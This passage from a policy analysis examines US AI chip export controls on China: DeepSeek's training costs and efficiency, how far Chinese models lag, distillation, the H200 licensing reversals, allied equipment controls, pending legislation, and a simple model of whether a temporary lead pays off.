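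The 5,000 chip-hours for post-training look especially small, partly because DeepSeek took reasoning examples from its own R1 series of models, whose development the figure doesn't include. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a much smaller American model, suggests how much computing such totals leave out. The model's developers ran four versions side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to choose a single setting for one stage of post-training. That test took about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for V3's entire post-training.

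The 5.6 million dollars is thus roughly the cost of training V3 again with a known method. Developing the method cost more, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much. Later developers can spend less because they can read a published method and skip most of the failed experiments.

### V4 and its successor

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, assuming six operations per active parameter for each token. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips when training V3, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to do this training.

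V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same calculation. The computation used in DeepSeek's largest training run therefore tripled in sixteen months, while doubling every six months would have multiplied it by more than six. This is one of the clearer signs in DeepSeek's technical papers that the company was short of chips, although the calculation leaves out post-training, which may have grown faster.

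V4's larger savings come when the model is run. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. To achieve this, DeepSeek merged the cache entries for neighbouring tokens and had the model look up only the most relevant ones.

The next model came five months later. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its main part has 552 billion parameters, and it uses 16 billion of them when generating text and 8 billion when processing a prompt. Before post-training, it was about as good as V4-Pro on DeepSeek's own tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. If training on its 45 trillion tokens used 16 billion parameters per token, the run took 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than half as many as V4-Pro's. Halving the compute in five months is faster than Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, but one comparison on a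 company's own tests can't establish a rate.

The cache now takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what it took in DeepSeek's first model. For a million-token conversation, the first model's cache would have filled the memory of nearly five H100s, while the new one needs less than a gigabyte.

### Whether the savings cancel a chip advantage

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes DeepSeek's V3 as evidence that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop models from improving in the targeted countries. That is surely right, but the controls only have to keep those countries behind, and American laboratories can also learn from DeepSeek's papers.

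*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The first is an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The second is a performance effect, in which each developer can get more performance for the same money, so those who spend the most stay ahead and reach new abilities first.

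Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. A tenfold improvement takes about twenty months at Amodei's rate.

| Effective compute, in invented units | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100 | 10 |
| Both use the new method | 1,000 | 100 |
| Only the Chinese laboratory uses it | 100 | 100 |

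As in the earlier example, a method that both laboratories use leaves the ratio between them unchanged. China catches up only if its laboratory is ten times as efficient as the American one, and it keeps up only until the Americans copy its method.

DeepSeek publishes its methods, which makes them easier to copy, but Liang still sees a lasting advantage in cost. He told investors that American companies don't learn to economise because they don't need to, according to The Low Down's *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Fundraising Meeting*. He also thought that Alibaba and Tencent probably paid several times as much as DeepSeek to run a model, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). If he is right, even companies in the same country can read a published method and not get its full benefit. But the leading American laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and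 outsiders can't tell which side has more methods that the other lacks. By the formula above, if Chinese laboratories learn every American method a year late, their lag grows by six months.

The smaller developer does catch up on tasks that have a ceiling, like the coding tasks in Amodei's example. Pilz and colleagues point out that computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader would add almost no value. In the table, if the most useful model needs only 100 units, the American lead stops mattering once both developers have the new method. DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks but admits that it trails much larger models on scientific work that needs expert knowledge. The 95% figure is advertising, but if everyday office work is close to its ceiling, a chip advantage will matter mainly for science,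 advanced software and other hard problems.

Some savings are larger on the newest chips, which Chinese companies find hardest to get. V4 stores its experts as 4-bit numbers. This doesn't speed up arithmetic on existing hardware, but it could make future chips a third more efficient at those calculations. Nvidia says its GB200 system runs V4-Pro with 30 times the performance per watt of the H200. Nvidia sells both and chose the comparison, so the figure may overstate the gain. Still, an American company with the newer system can probably run DeepSeek's own model more cheaply than most Chinese companies can.

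### Whether finding better methods takes many chips

The leader's advantage would also grow if new methods worked better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested whether they do by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly loose standard of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter standard, which takes larger training runs.

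If a new method gave the American laboratory in the table a 29-fold gain and the Chinese one only a 7.9-fold gain, the tenfold gap between them would grow to 37-fold, measured in the compute the old method would have needed for the same results. A small laboratory might also reject a good method because its tests are too small to show the benefit.

The same study gives a reason not to apply this to every improvement. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters, and the changes that separate a modern transformer from an early one, gave the same gain at every scale tested. Researchers can find such improvements with small experiments. The transformer itself is the big exception, but it dates from 2017 and every laboratory has it.

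Liang told investors that free exploration "doesn't burn cards" and mostly needs ideas. But in Wu's translation, he also blames China's shortage of experienced researchers on a shortage of compute, because people who can run fewer experiments learn less. Both claims can be true if inventing a method takes little compute but proving that it works at full size takes a lot. DeepSeek's compressed attention began as one young researcher's idea, but a team then spent months getting it to work.

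Lin Junyang of Alibaba described the second problem at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that Chinese companies use most of their stretched computing power to deliver current projects, while companies like OpenAI have plenty of chips for exploring future designs, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. The evidence so far suggests that a shortage of chips has not stopped China from finding important methods, but it probably reduces how many a laboratory can test at full size.

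### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by giving models the same tests and counting the months between the first American model to reach a score and the first Chinese model to match it. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

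| Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| DeepSeek, on V4-Pro's reasoning | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Liang Wenfeng, in the minutes | May 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | about 6.5 months |
| American and Chinese researchers, in Mint | November 2026 | roughly 6 months |

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, estimated that the company was about a year further behind American laboratories than its technical report claimed, although the two estimates were given only a month apart. He described a lag of three to six months as a future goal, while the report claimed DeepSeek had already achieved it. The two estimates probably measure different things. The report compares V4-Pro with released American models on reasoning tests, where it does unusually well. It was further behind in general knowledge. Liang may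 have been thinking of everything American laboratories can do, including the very large models that DeepSeek lacks the resources to train.

Tests also miss unreleased models, so they can understate China's lag if American companies are holding back better ones. Tang Jie of Zhipu complained that Chinese companies publish their models and scores while American frontier models stay closed, according to the summary site Stellar Moments. He compared it to a race in which a runner sees only the competitor's shadow. Release dates can overstate the lag when a Chinese laboratory holds back a finished model, as DeepSeek may have done while adapting V4 to Huawei's chips.

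The measured lag has not grown. In January 2025 Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind, and the estimates from late 2026 are slightly shorter. Yet DeepSeek's largest training run has doubled in size only about every ten months. If American runs doubled every six months and both sides had the same methods, DeepSeek should have fallen a further two and a half months behind each year, or four to five months over the whole period. The measured lag may have held steady because DeepSeek's methods improved faster than American ones, because other Chinese laboratories had more compute, or because the tests became too easy to show the gap.

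A short lag is evidence against the hope that controls would keep China far from the frontier, but the controls could still be having an effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing China's lag with the lag it would have had without them. By the formula above, the Institute for Progress's sixteenfold gap in training compute corresponds to a lag of 12 months. If free trade in chips had reduced the ratio to four, the lag would be six months, so the controls would be adding six months. If better methods or copying then took six months off either lag, Chinese models might be level with American ones today without the controls, instead of six months behind.

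The lag also depends on Chinese teams having someone to follow. Yao Shunyu of Tencent told the same Beijing conference that Chinese teams can catch up fast once others have shown that an approach works. A follower can skip the approaches that failed, which keeps the lag short while America leads. But the short lag is not evidence that a Chinese laboratory could go as fast if it had to discover for itself which approaches work.

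### Learning from American models' answers

Developers can also follow the leaders through distillation, which means sending a strong model a large number of questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. Their model learns how the stronger one reasons or uses tools, and they don't have to pay experts for examples. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

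In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that, according to one American official, Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

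DeepSeek's own papers also use the word "distillation", but with a different meaning. To build V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then used them as teachers to merge their skills into one model. The merged model writes an answer, and the specialists supply the probability they would have given to every possible next token. This requires full access to the teacher models, which American companies don't give their customers. DeepSeek's use of the technique on its own models is therefore not evidence that it copied anyone else's.

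Copied answers can replace only part of the work. Suppose an American company charges 10 dollars per million tokens. Ten billion tokens of answers, plenty for many kinds of post-training, would cost 100,000 dollars. Replacing all 33 trillion tokens of V4-Pro's training text would cost 330 million dollars, and the seller would almost certainly notice. Training on copied text would also take as much computation per token as training on any other text. Distillation therefore mostly saves experts' time and experiments in post-training, where Liang said American companies had started earlier. He told investors that half of his core researchers were labelling data, which suggests that good examples were scarce at DeepSeek and that copied ones would be valuable.

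The Institute for Progress's figures put a rough upper limit on how much distillation can explain. With 16 times less compute and the same methods, China should be 12 months behind, but the measured lag is about six and a half. Distillation can explain at most the difference of five and a half months, which equals a 3.5-fold difference in effective compute. Any Chinese lead in methods, the advantage of following a proven approach, and tests that overstate Chinese models' abilities would also account for some of those months. The figures are consistent with the American official's claim that distillation is the "main reason", but they don't establish it.

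Distillation alone can't put a model ahead of the one it learns from on the abilities it copies. The developer has to wait for the American model, collect its answers, train and test, which together take at least weeks and probably months. If American companies became better at blocking distillation, the lag would probably grow first in tool use and long tasks, where good examples are most expensive.

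### Serving users after the training is done

A company that trains a model with little compute still needs chips to run it. Each token takes a third as much arithmetic in use as in training, so serving users takes as much compute as the main training run once they have used three times the number of training tokens. For V4-Pro, that is 99 trillion tokens. If 50 million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, a plausible amount for people who use AI agents, they would reach that total in about twenty days.

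By choosing smaller models, Chinese companies can serve many more people with each chip, though the models are less capable. A model with 800 billion active parameters needs 16 times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro, and an investor at Liang's meeting said such a model was too expensive to offer widely.

A chip's memory matters as much as its arithmetic. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports one expert's view that Chinese chips already process prompts well but lag in the memory performance needed to generate answers. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash suits such chips better than its predecessors did because its caches take up less memory. With its 96 gigabytes of memory used only for caches, Huawei's Ascend 950DT could hold those of about 108 conversations of a million tokens each, compared with about 27 for V4-Flash. DeepSeek has in effect found a partial substitute for the HBM that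 China can't yet make in volume, and export rules can't take that substitute away. But anyone can download V4.1-Flash, so American companies with much more HBM can save memory in the same way.

How much this relieves the shortage depends on how fast use grows. A laboratory with 20,000 chips might need 12,000 to serve its users, leaving 8,000 for research and training. If a new method halves the chips needed to serve the same use, the laboratory can move 6,000 to research and training. But if use also doubles, serving will need those 6,000 chips again. Agents are pushing use up quickly, because they read long files and call tools repeatedly for a single request. When V4 came out, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* described competitors already rationing their services. Liang expected a lower price to bring DeepSeek little extra use, but he was talking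 about the tasks people gave its models in May 2026. If later models can work unattended for days, the growth in tokens may far exceed what a fourfold saving in memory can offset.

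## Whether governments will keep the controls in force

American companies would sell Chinese laboratories the chips they lack if US officials allowed it. In 2025 officials changed course three times on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, so their decisions are a good test of whether the controls can survive politics.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip. It told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would apply "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The department let sales resume in July. Jensen Huang then agreed to give the government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

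The supercomputer risk remained after those three months. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to the reversal. He pointed out that Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on H20s, probably on a cluster big enough to count as a supercomputer under American rules.

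On 8 December President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and that its American competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. He said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. He also said it would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". None of these reasons implies that the chip had become safer to sell. In eight months, the US government had gone from restricting a chip with a TPP of about 2,370 to offering one with about 15,800.

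The 2018 export control law let BIS put the decision into effect five weeks later without public notice or comment. A president can therefore loosen the controls within weeks, and a successor can reverse the change just as fast.

The Bureau of Industry and Security capped the number of chips a company can ship to China, as well as their TPP and memory bandwidth. Shipments of any model to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The cap should get tighter in practice, because American companies now mostly want newer chips and will add few H200s to the total. The rule also treats a buyer's sites differently depending on the country. Alibaba can get H200s for a site in Hangzhou if officials approve the application,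 but officials still presume refusal for its sites in Malaysia.

Washington still bars Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, from China. Trump has repeatedly said he supports this ban, even though he is close to Huang. The reversals have therefore changed how good a chip China may buy, but they have not lifted the ban on the best ones.

The 25% fee gives the government a financial interest in the sales, but one that is probably too small to decide its policy. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing and pay a 25% tariff on them before sending them to China. The administration probably chose an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so the tariff would have raised at most about $600 million,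 which is very little money for the federal government.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records for these sales. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smuggling. The table combines the committee's figures with later news reports of what happened to the chips.

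| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same months | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Delivered to large internet companies | about 10,000 each to several of them |

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips, which Chris McGuire called "astonishing".

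An H200 or MI325X is at least as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. It would add 19% to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress thinks China has. By the rough formulas above, this would shorten China's lag by three to six weeks. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million, the lag would have shrunk by two and a half to five months.

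But few of the chips arrived. The published records mark several of the largest orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Sales picked up in the autumn, but on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

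The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from Reuters, as reported in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and it fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 sells for. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the figure may be too high. If it is right, those chips need only Beijing's permission and no further US licence, because US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020.

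Companies often leave export licences unused. In 2021 another Republican congressman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved $61 billion of sales to Huawei and $42 billion to SMIC in less than six months, although both were on a trade blacklist. The department replied that companies use only about half of all licences, according to Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021). More unusually, the H200 approvals went unused because the buyers' own government held them back, even though they wanted the chips.

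### Beijing's refusal

Chinese regulators began steering buyers away from American chips soon after Washington allowed the H20 again. In August 2025 they told state-backed organisations to avoid it, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. When Trump approved the H200, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted, and considered letting companies import some only if they also bought Chinese chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that by January officials had told some companies H200s would be approved only in special circumstances, such as university research.

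This policy costs Chinese laboratories computing power they badly want, but it protects Huawei's home market from imports that Washington could cut off again.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already said by January that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. As long as Beijing refuses the chip, an American ban on it would make little difference to how many chips China has. A ban would matter if Beijing changed its mind, because China couldn't then get the H200 legally. While licences are available, Chinese officials can admit enough H200s for the laboratories that need them most whenever Chinese chips fall too far short, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei.

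Beijing refused the H200, but it let its companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia for years and protested loudly when Washington restricted this in November 2026. Renting chips abroad takes fewer sales from Huawei in China than importing them would, and companies can stop renting when Chinese chips improve. The refusal is therefore good evidence that China wants to choose where and when to use American chips, but only weak evidence that it no longer needs them.

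### Rare earths and American restraint

China has export controls of its own. In December 2024 it retaliated against new American chip controls by banning sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, the month of the H20 restriction, Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, and in October it greatly widened those rules. It paused the October rules and the minerals ban after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce that autumn.

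Bresnick thinks the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a détente over technology. American restraint after the truce fits this explanation. As of July 2026, BIS had not added a Chinese company to its main blacklist since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee. Shepardson and Freifeld cite two people who said the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies its officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid tension with Beijing. The evidence is weaker for the H20 reversal, which came three months after the first rare-earth controls, because Nvidia was also lobbying hard for it.

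China hasn't given up any of these controls. In November 2026 it extended the pause on its wider rare-earth rules until 10 January 2027, and the pause on the minerals ban until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension suspends the restrictions aimed at the United States but does not eliminate China's export-control system. China still forbids sales for American military use.

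### The Netherlands and Japan

The equipment controls depend on allied governments as well as Washington. According to figures cited by the American Action Forum, American companies account for 41% of the value added in the chipmaking-equipment industry, and European and Japanese companies for 24% each. If the Dutch company ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron could sell freely to China, China could replace many of the machines that American companies are barred from selling it.

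The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict sales of the most advanced machines but let their companies maintain those China already has. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can service advanced tools even in factories known to make advanced chips, while American toolmakers can't. This is a large gap because the machines need regular repairs and spare parts. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of the machines China owns, whereas a ban on sales limits only how many it can add.

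Changes in US policy make it harder for Washington to ask its allies for stricter controls. Chatham House argues that allies need a stable American position, and that the reversals on AI chips have left the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan unsure how to plan. The Dutch can also complain of unequal treatment, because Washington wants ASML to sell less to China while taking a quarter of the price of the AI chips that Nvidia sells there.

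### What Congress would write into law

Members of both parties want to put some of the controls into law because presidents have changed them easily. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Both houses still have to pass the package, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage.

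| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access | Attached to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad | Attached to the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Writes equipment controls into law and pushes allies to match them | Attached to the defence bill |
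| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce require licences for renting computing power | Passed by the House, but not among the three |

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Support for such measures has since grown. Mast's committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, over Sacks's objections, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Huang, the industry's best-known lobbyist, was then weakened by his brief resignation in November over affairs that included one with a suspected Chinese spy. Democrats, who will control both houses from January, also support the bills. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to use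 its location software, which had been optional.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would constrain a president less than its supporters suggest. Its ban on Blackwell-class chips could end in mid-2028, and Nvidia's best chips double in calculating speed roughly every 18 months. As introduced, the bill would also give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But a president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Congress could rarely stop a sale that the president really wanted.

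The MATCH Act would last longer. It names Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and CXMT, and ChinaTalk writes that no later administration could lift these controls on its own. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). This threat may work quickly, but it also gives ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design American parts out of their machines.

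Lawmakers have already softened the bill's limits on servicing. ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with US permission, which officials could grant generously or sparingly. The administration would also decide how strictly to enforce the law.

The Remote Access Security Act would fill a gap in BIS's powers by letting it control the rental of chips, including chips that a data centre already owns. The November rule mainly controls the supply of chips to data centres.

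### Controls as something to trade

At the July hearing, Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. Chatham House criticises both recent administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. Bresnick fears that Washington is giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. On this view, the controls will last only until Beijing offers or threatens enough to get them lifted.

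The bargaining can also be taken as a sign that the controls work, since nobody makes concessions to remove a rule that does no harm. Beijing's behaviour supports this better for some controls than for others. It has admitted few H200s, so Washington made a concession that China was in no hurry to use. It reacted much more strongly to the November rule on rented chips. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That suggests Beijing valued American restraint and had counted on it as part of the truce.

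Even a valuable control may not last, because the most valuable controls are also the ones a negotiator can get the most for. What Washington gives up matters more than whether it bargains. It can issue a postponed rule later, but it can't recover the lost time. Chinese companies used the eighteen months after May 2025 to rent a lot of computing power in Southeast Asia. Once Washington allows chips to be sold, it can't take them back. Beijing has so far offered pauses that it renews for a few months at a time. Allowing chip sales in exchange for such a pause is a poor bargain, because Washington may have to make another concession when the pause runs out.

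The tightening of November 2026 shows that détente had not completely stopped Washington from strengthening the controls. BIS released its rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, acting at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Beijing protested, but a week later it extended the pause on its minerals ban. Washington may have overestimated the damage that tightening earlier would have done, though Beijing could still retaliate when the pauses end in January.

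One tightening doesn't prove that the policy has settled. The rule came out in the week after Huang resigned, and Trump helped him return a week later. Washington could also trade away much of the rule without changing its text, by approving licences for data centres with large Chinese customers, and outsiders might not find out until Congress published the records.

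## Whether a temporary lead is enough

The controls could be worth imposing even if Washington gives them up in a few years, provided something important happens while they work. Many supporters already argue this, and Chatham House, which is more critical, also describes the purpose of the controls as giving the United States more time. Whether a few years are enough depends on what AI can do by then and how the United States has used the time.

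### Sullivan and Feldman's possible futures

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States imposed the chip controls. In January 2026 he and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They think people who argue about AI policy often disagree about the future without saying so. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or level off for a long time. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to be first or planning to imitate later.

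The answers combine into eight possible futures. In the four where China is racing, they value export controls as follows:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy some time |
| AI levels off | Valuable, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |

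The evidence from 2026 suggests that catching up is fairly easy. Chinese models match American ones after about six months, although Chinese chips are years behind, because Chinese developers benefit from copying and shared methods, not because China has its own hardware. Sullivan and Feldman call chip controls less compelling in this case than in other futures, but still useful. Sullivan had sounded much surer a month earlier, when he told the New York Times that approving H200 exports was "nuts".

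They advise officials to choose the future that seems most likely to them, then check that each policy would also be bearable in the worst of the others. They prefer policies that a government can reverse if it has guessed wrong.

### The reply from Brookings

Mark MacCarthy answered them in February in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). He agrees that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence, but thinks superintelligence is not close. He cites Chris Miller's account that "the real cause" of the 2022 controls was that the National Security Council had concluded advanced chips would drive progress in AI, though the published rule was mostly about weapons. If superintelligence had been a few years off and had needed chips that only America could supply, MacCarthy writes, a blockade might have made sense.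 But training ever larger models "seems to have hit a wall", and Zhipu had produced a good coding model entirely on Chinese chips. In those circumstances, he argues, strict controls would mainly give Huawei the top end of the world's biggest chip market.

The stall in AI progress did not last. By September an American company's AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto takes this as a sign of how far ahead the leading American companies are. But MacCarthy's reasoning is conditional on decisive AI being decades away, and anyone who still expects that can accept the rest of it.

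He also treats two of Sullivan and Feldman's questions as one, as if superintelligence would necessarily be hard to copy. In their scheme, controls keep much of their value even without superintelligence, as long as catching up is hard. If China has good chips of its own, controls lose nearly all their value, even when superintelligence is close.

### An advantage now and a cost later

A small model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the controls add six months to China's lag today, and that this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing in year ten, when China can supply itself. Suppose also that they build up China's chip industry, and that this shortens the lag by 0.2 months for each year they are in force, up to two months. Finally, suppose that AI becomes decisive in year T, in the sense that whoever is ahead then gains a lasting economic or military advantage. For any T up to ten:

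months gained = 6 × (1 − T ÷ 10) − 0.2 × T

All these figures are illustrative. The six months matches the earlier example, in which the controls raised America's advantage in training compute from fourfold to sixteenfold. Ten years is roughly how long Chinese chip output would take to reach a quarter of Nvidia's if Epoch AI's projected trend continued.

| AI becomes decisive in | Advantage left, in months | Cost of a stronger Chinese industry, in months | Net gain from the controls, in months |
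|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Year 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Year 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Year 12 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

In the model, the controls start to do more harm than good in the middle of year eight, more than two years before China can supply itself. If China needed only five years to supply itself and the harm reached two months by then, this would happen before the end of year four. Counting the sales that American companies lose, which the model leaves out, would make the date earlier still.

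Nobody knows T, so a government has to decide under uncertainty. If AI will become decisive in either year 2 or year 12, the controls are worth having on these figures when the chance of the early date is above 31%. This calculation assumes that a month of lead is equally valuable on both dates. But a very early date would probably mean that AI had begun to improve itself, and a month might then matter far more. If it mattered five times as much, a chance of just over 8% would be enough. Sullivan and MacCarthy could therefore agree on the most likely date and still disagree about the controls.

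The harm in the third column is the most doubtful part. China decided before 2022 to build its own chip industry, and if it would have built the same industry without the controls, the harm is zero. In that case the controls stop helping in year ten but never shorten China's lag, and the only argument left against them is that American companies lose business.

Washington could keep the controls now and drop them around year seven, but by then Chinese companies would have moved their software to Huawei's chips, and not all of them would switch back. Selling chips early is no easier to undo. Sullivan and Feldman's preference for reversible policies is therefore less helpful here than it might seem.

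### When AI speeds up AI research

A six-month lead would be worth more if AI took over much of the work of improving AI. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one when its models become good enough to make research four times as fast. When the Chinese laboratory reaches the same point six months later, the American one will have made progress that would have taken two years at the earlier pace.

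If the Chinese laboratory then gets the same fourfold speed-up, it stays six months behind, but the difference between the two countries' best models on any given day is four times what it was. The lag grows only if the Chinese laboratory gets a smaller speed-up, for example because it has fewer chips on which to run AI researchers and their experiments. With a twofold speed-up, it would be twelve months behind after another year.

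Steady measurements of China's lag are therefore weak evidence of whether this has begun. Sullivan and Feldman mention that such a lead could reinforce itself until nobody could catch up, but they treat that as an extreme case.

The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from the companies. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. The same month, a Google executive spoke of early signs of self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems. Even with AI writing most of the code, the time it takes to run experiments or for people to decide what to try could still limit the pace of research. In November, Amodei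 said that AI could not yet build its successor without people, but might be able to soon.

Copying could also keep the lead short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that China seems closest to the United States in coding by AI agents, which is also where it has copied most. An American company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Because AI research is largely software work, Chinese laboratories' models might start speeding up research sooner than their lag in other subjects suggests.

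### Being first and being widespread

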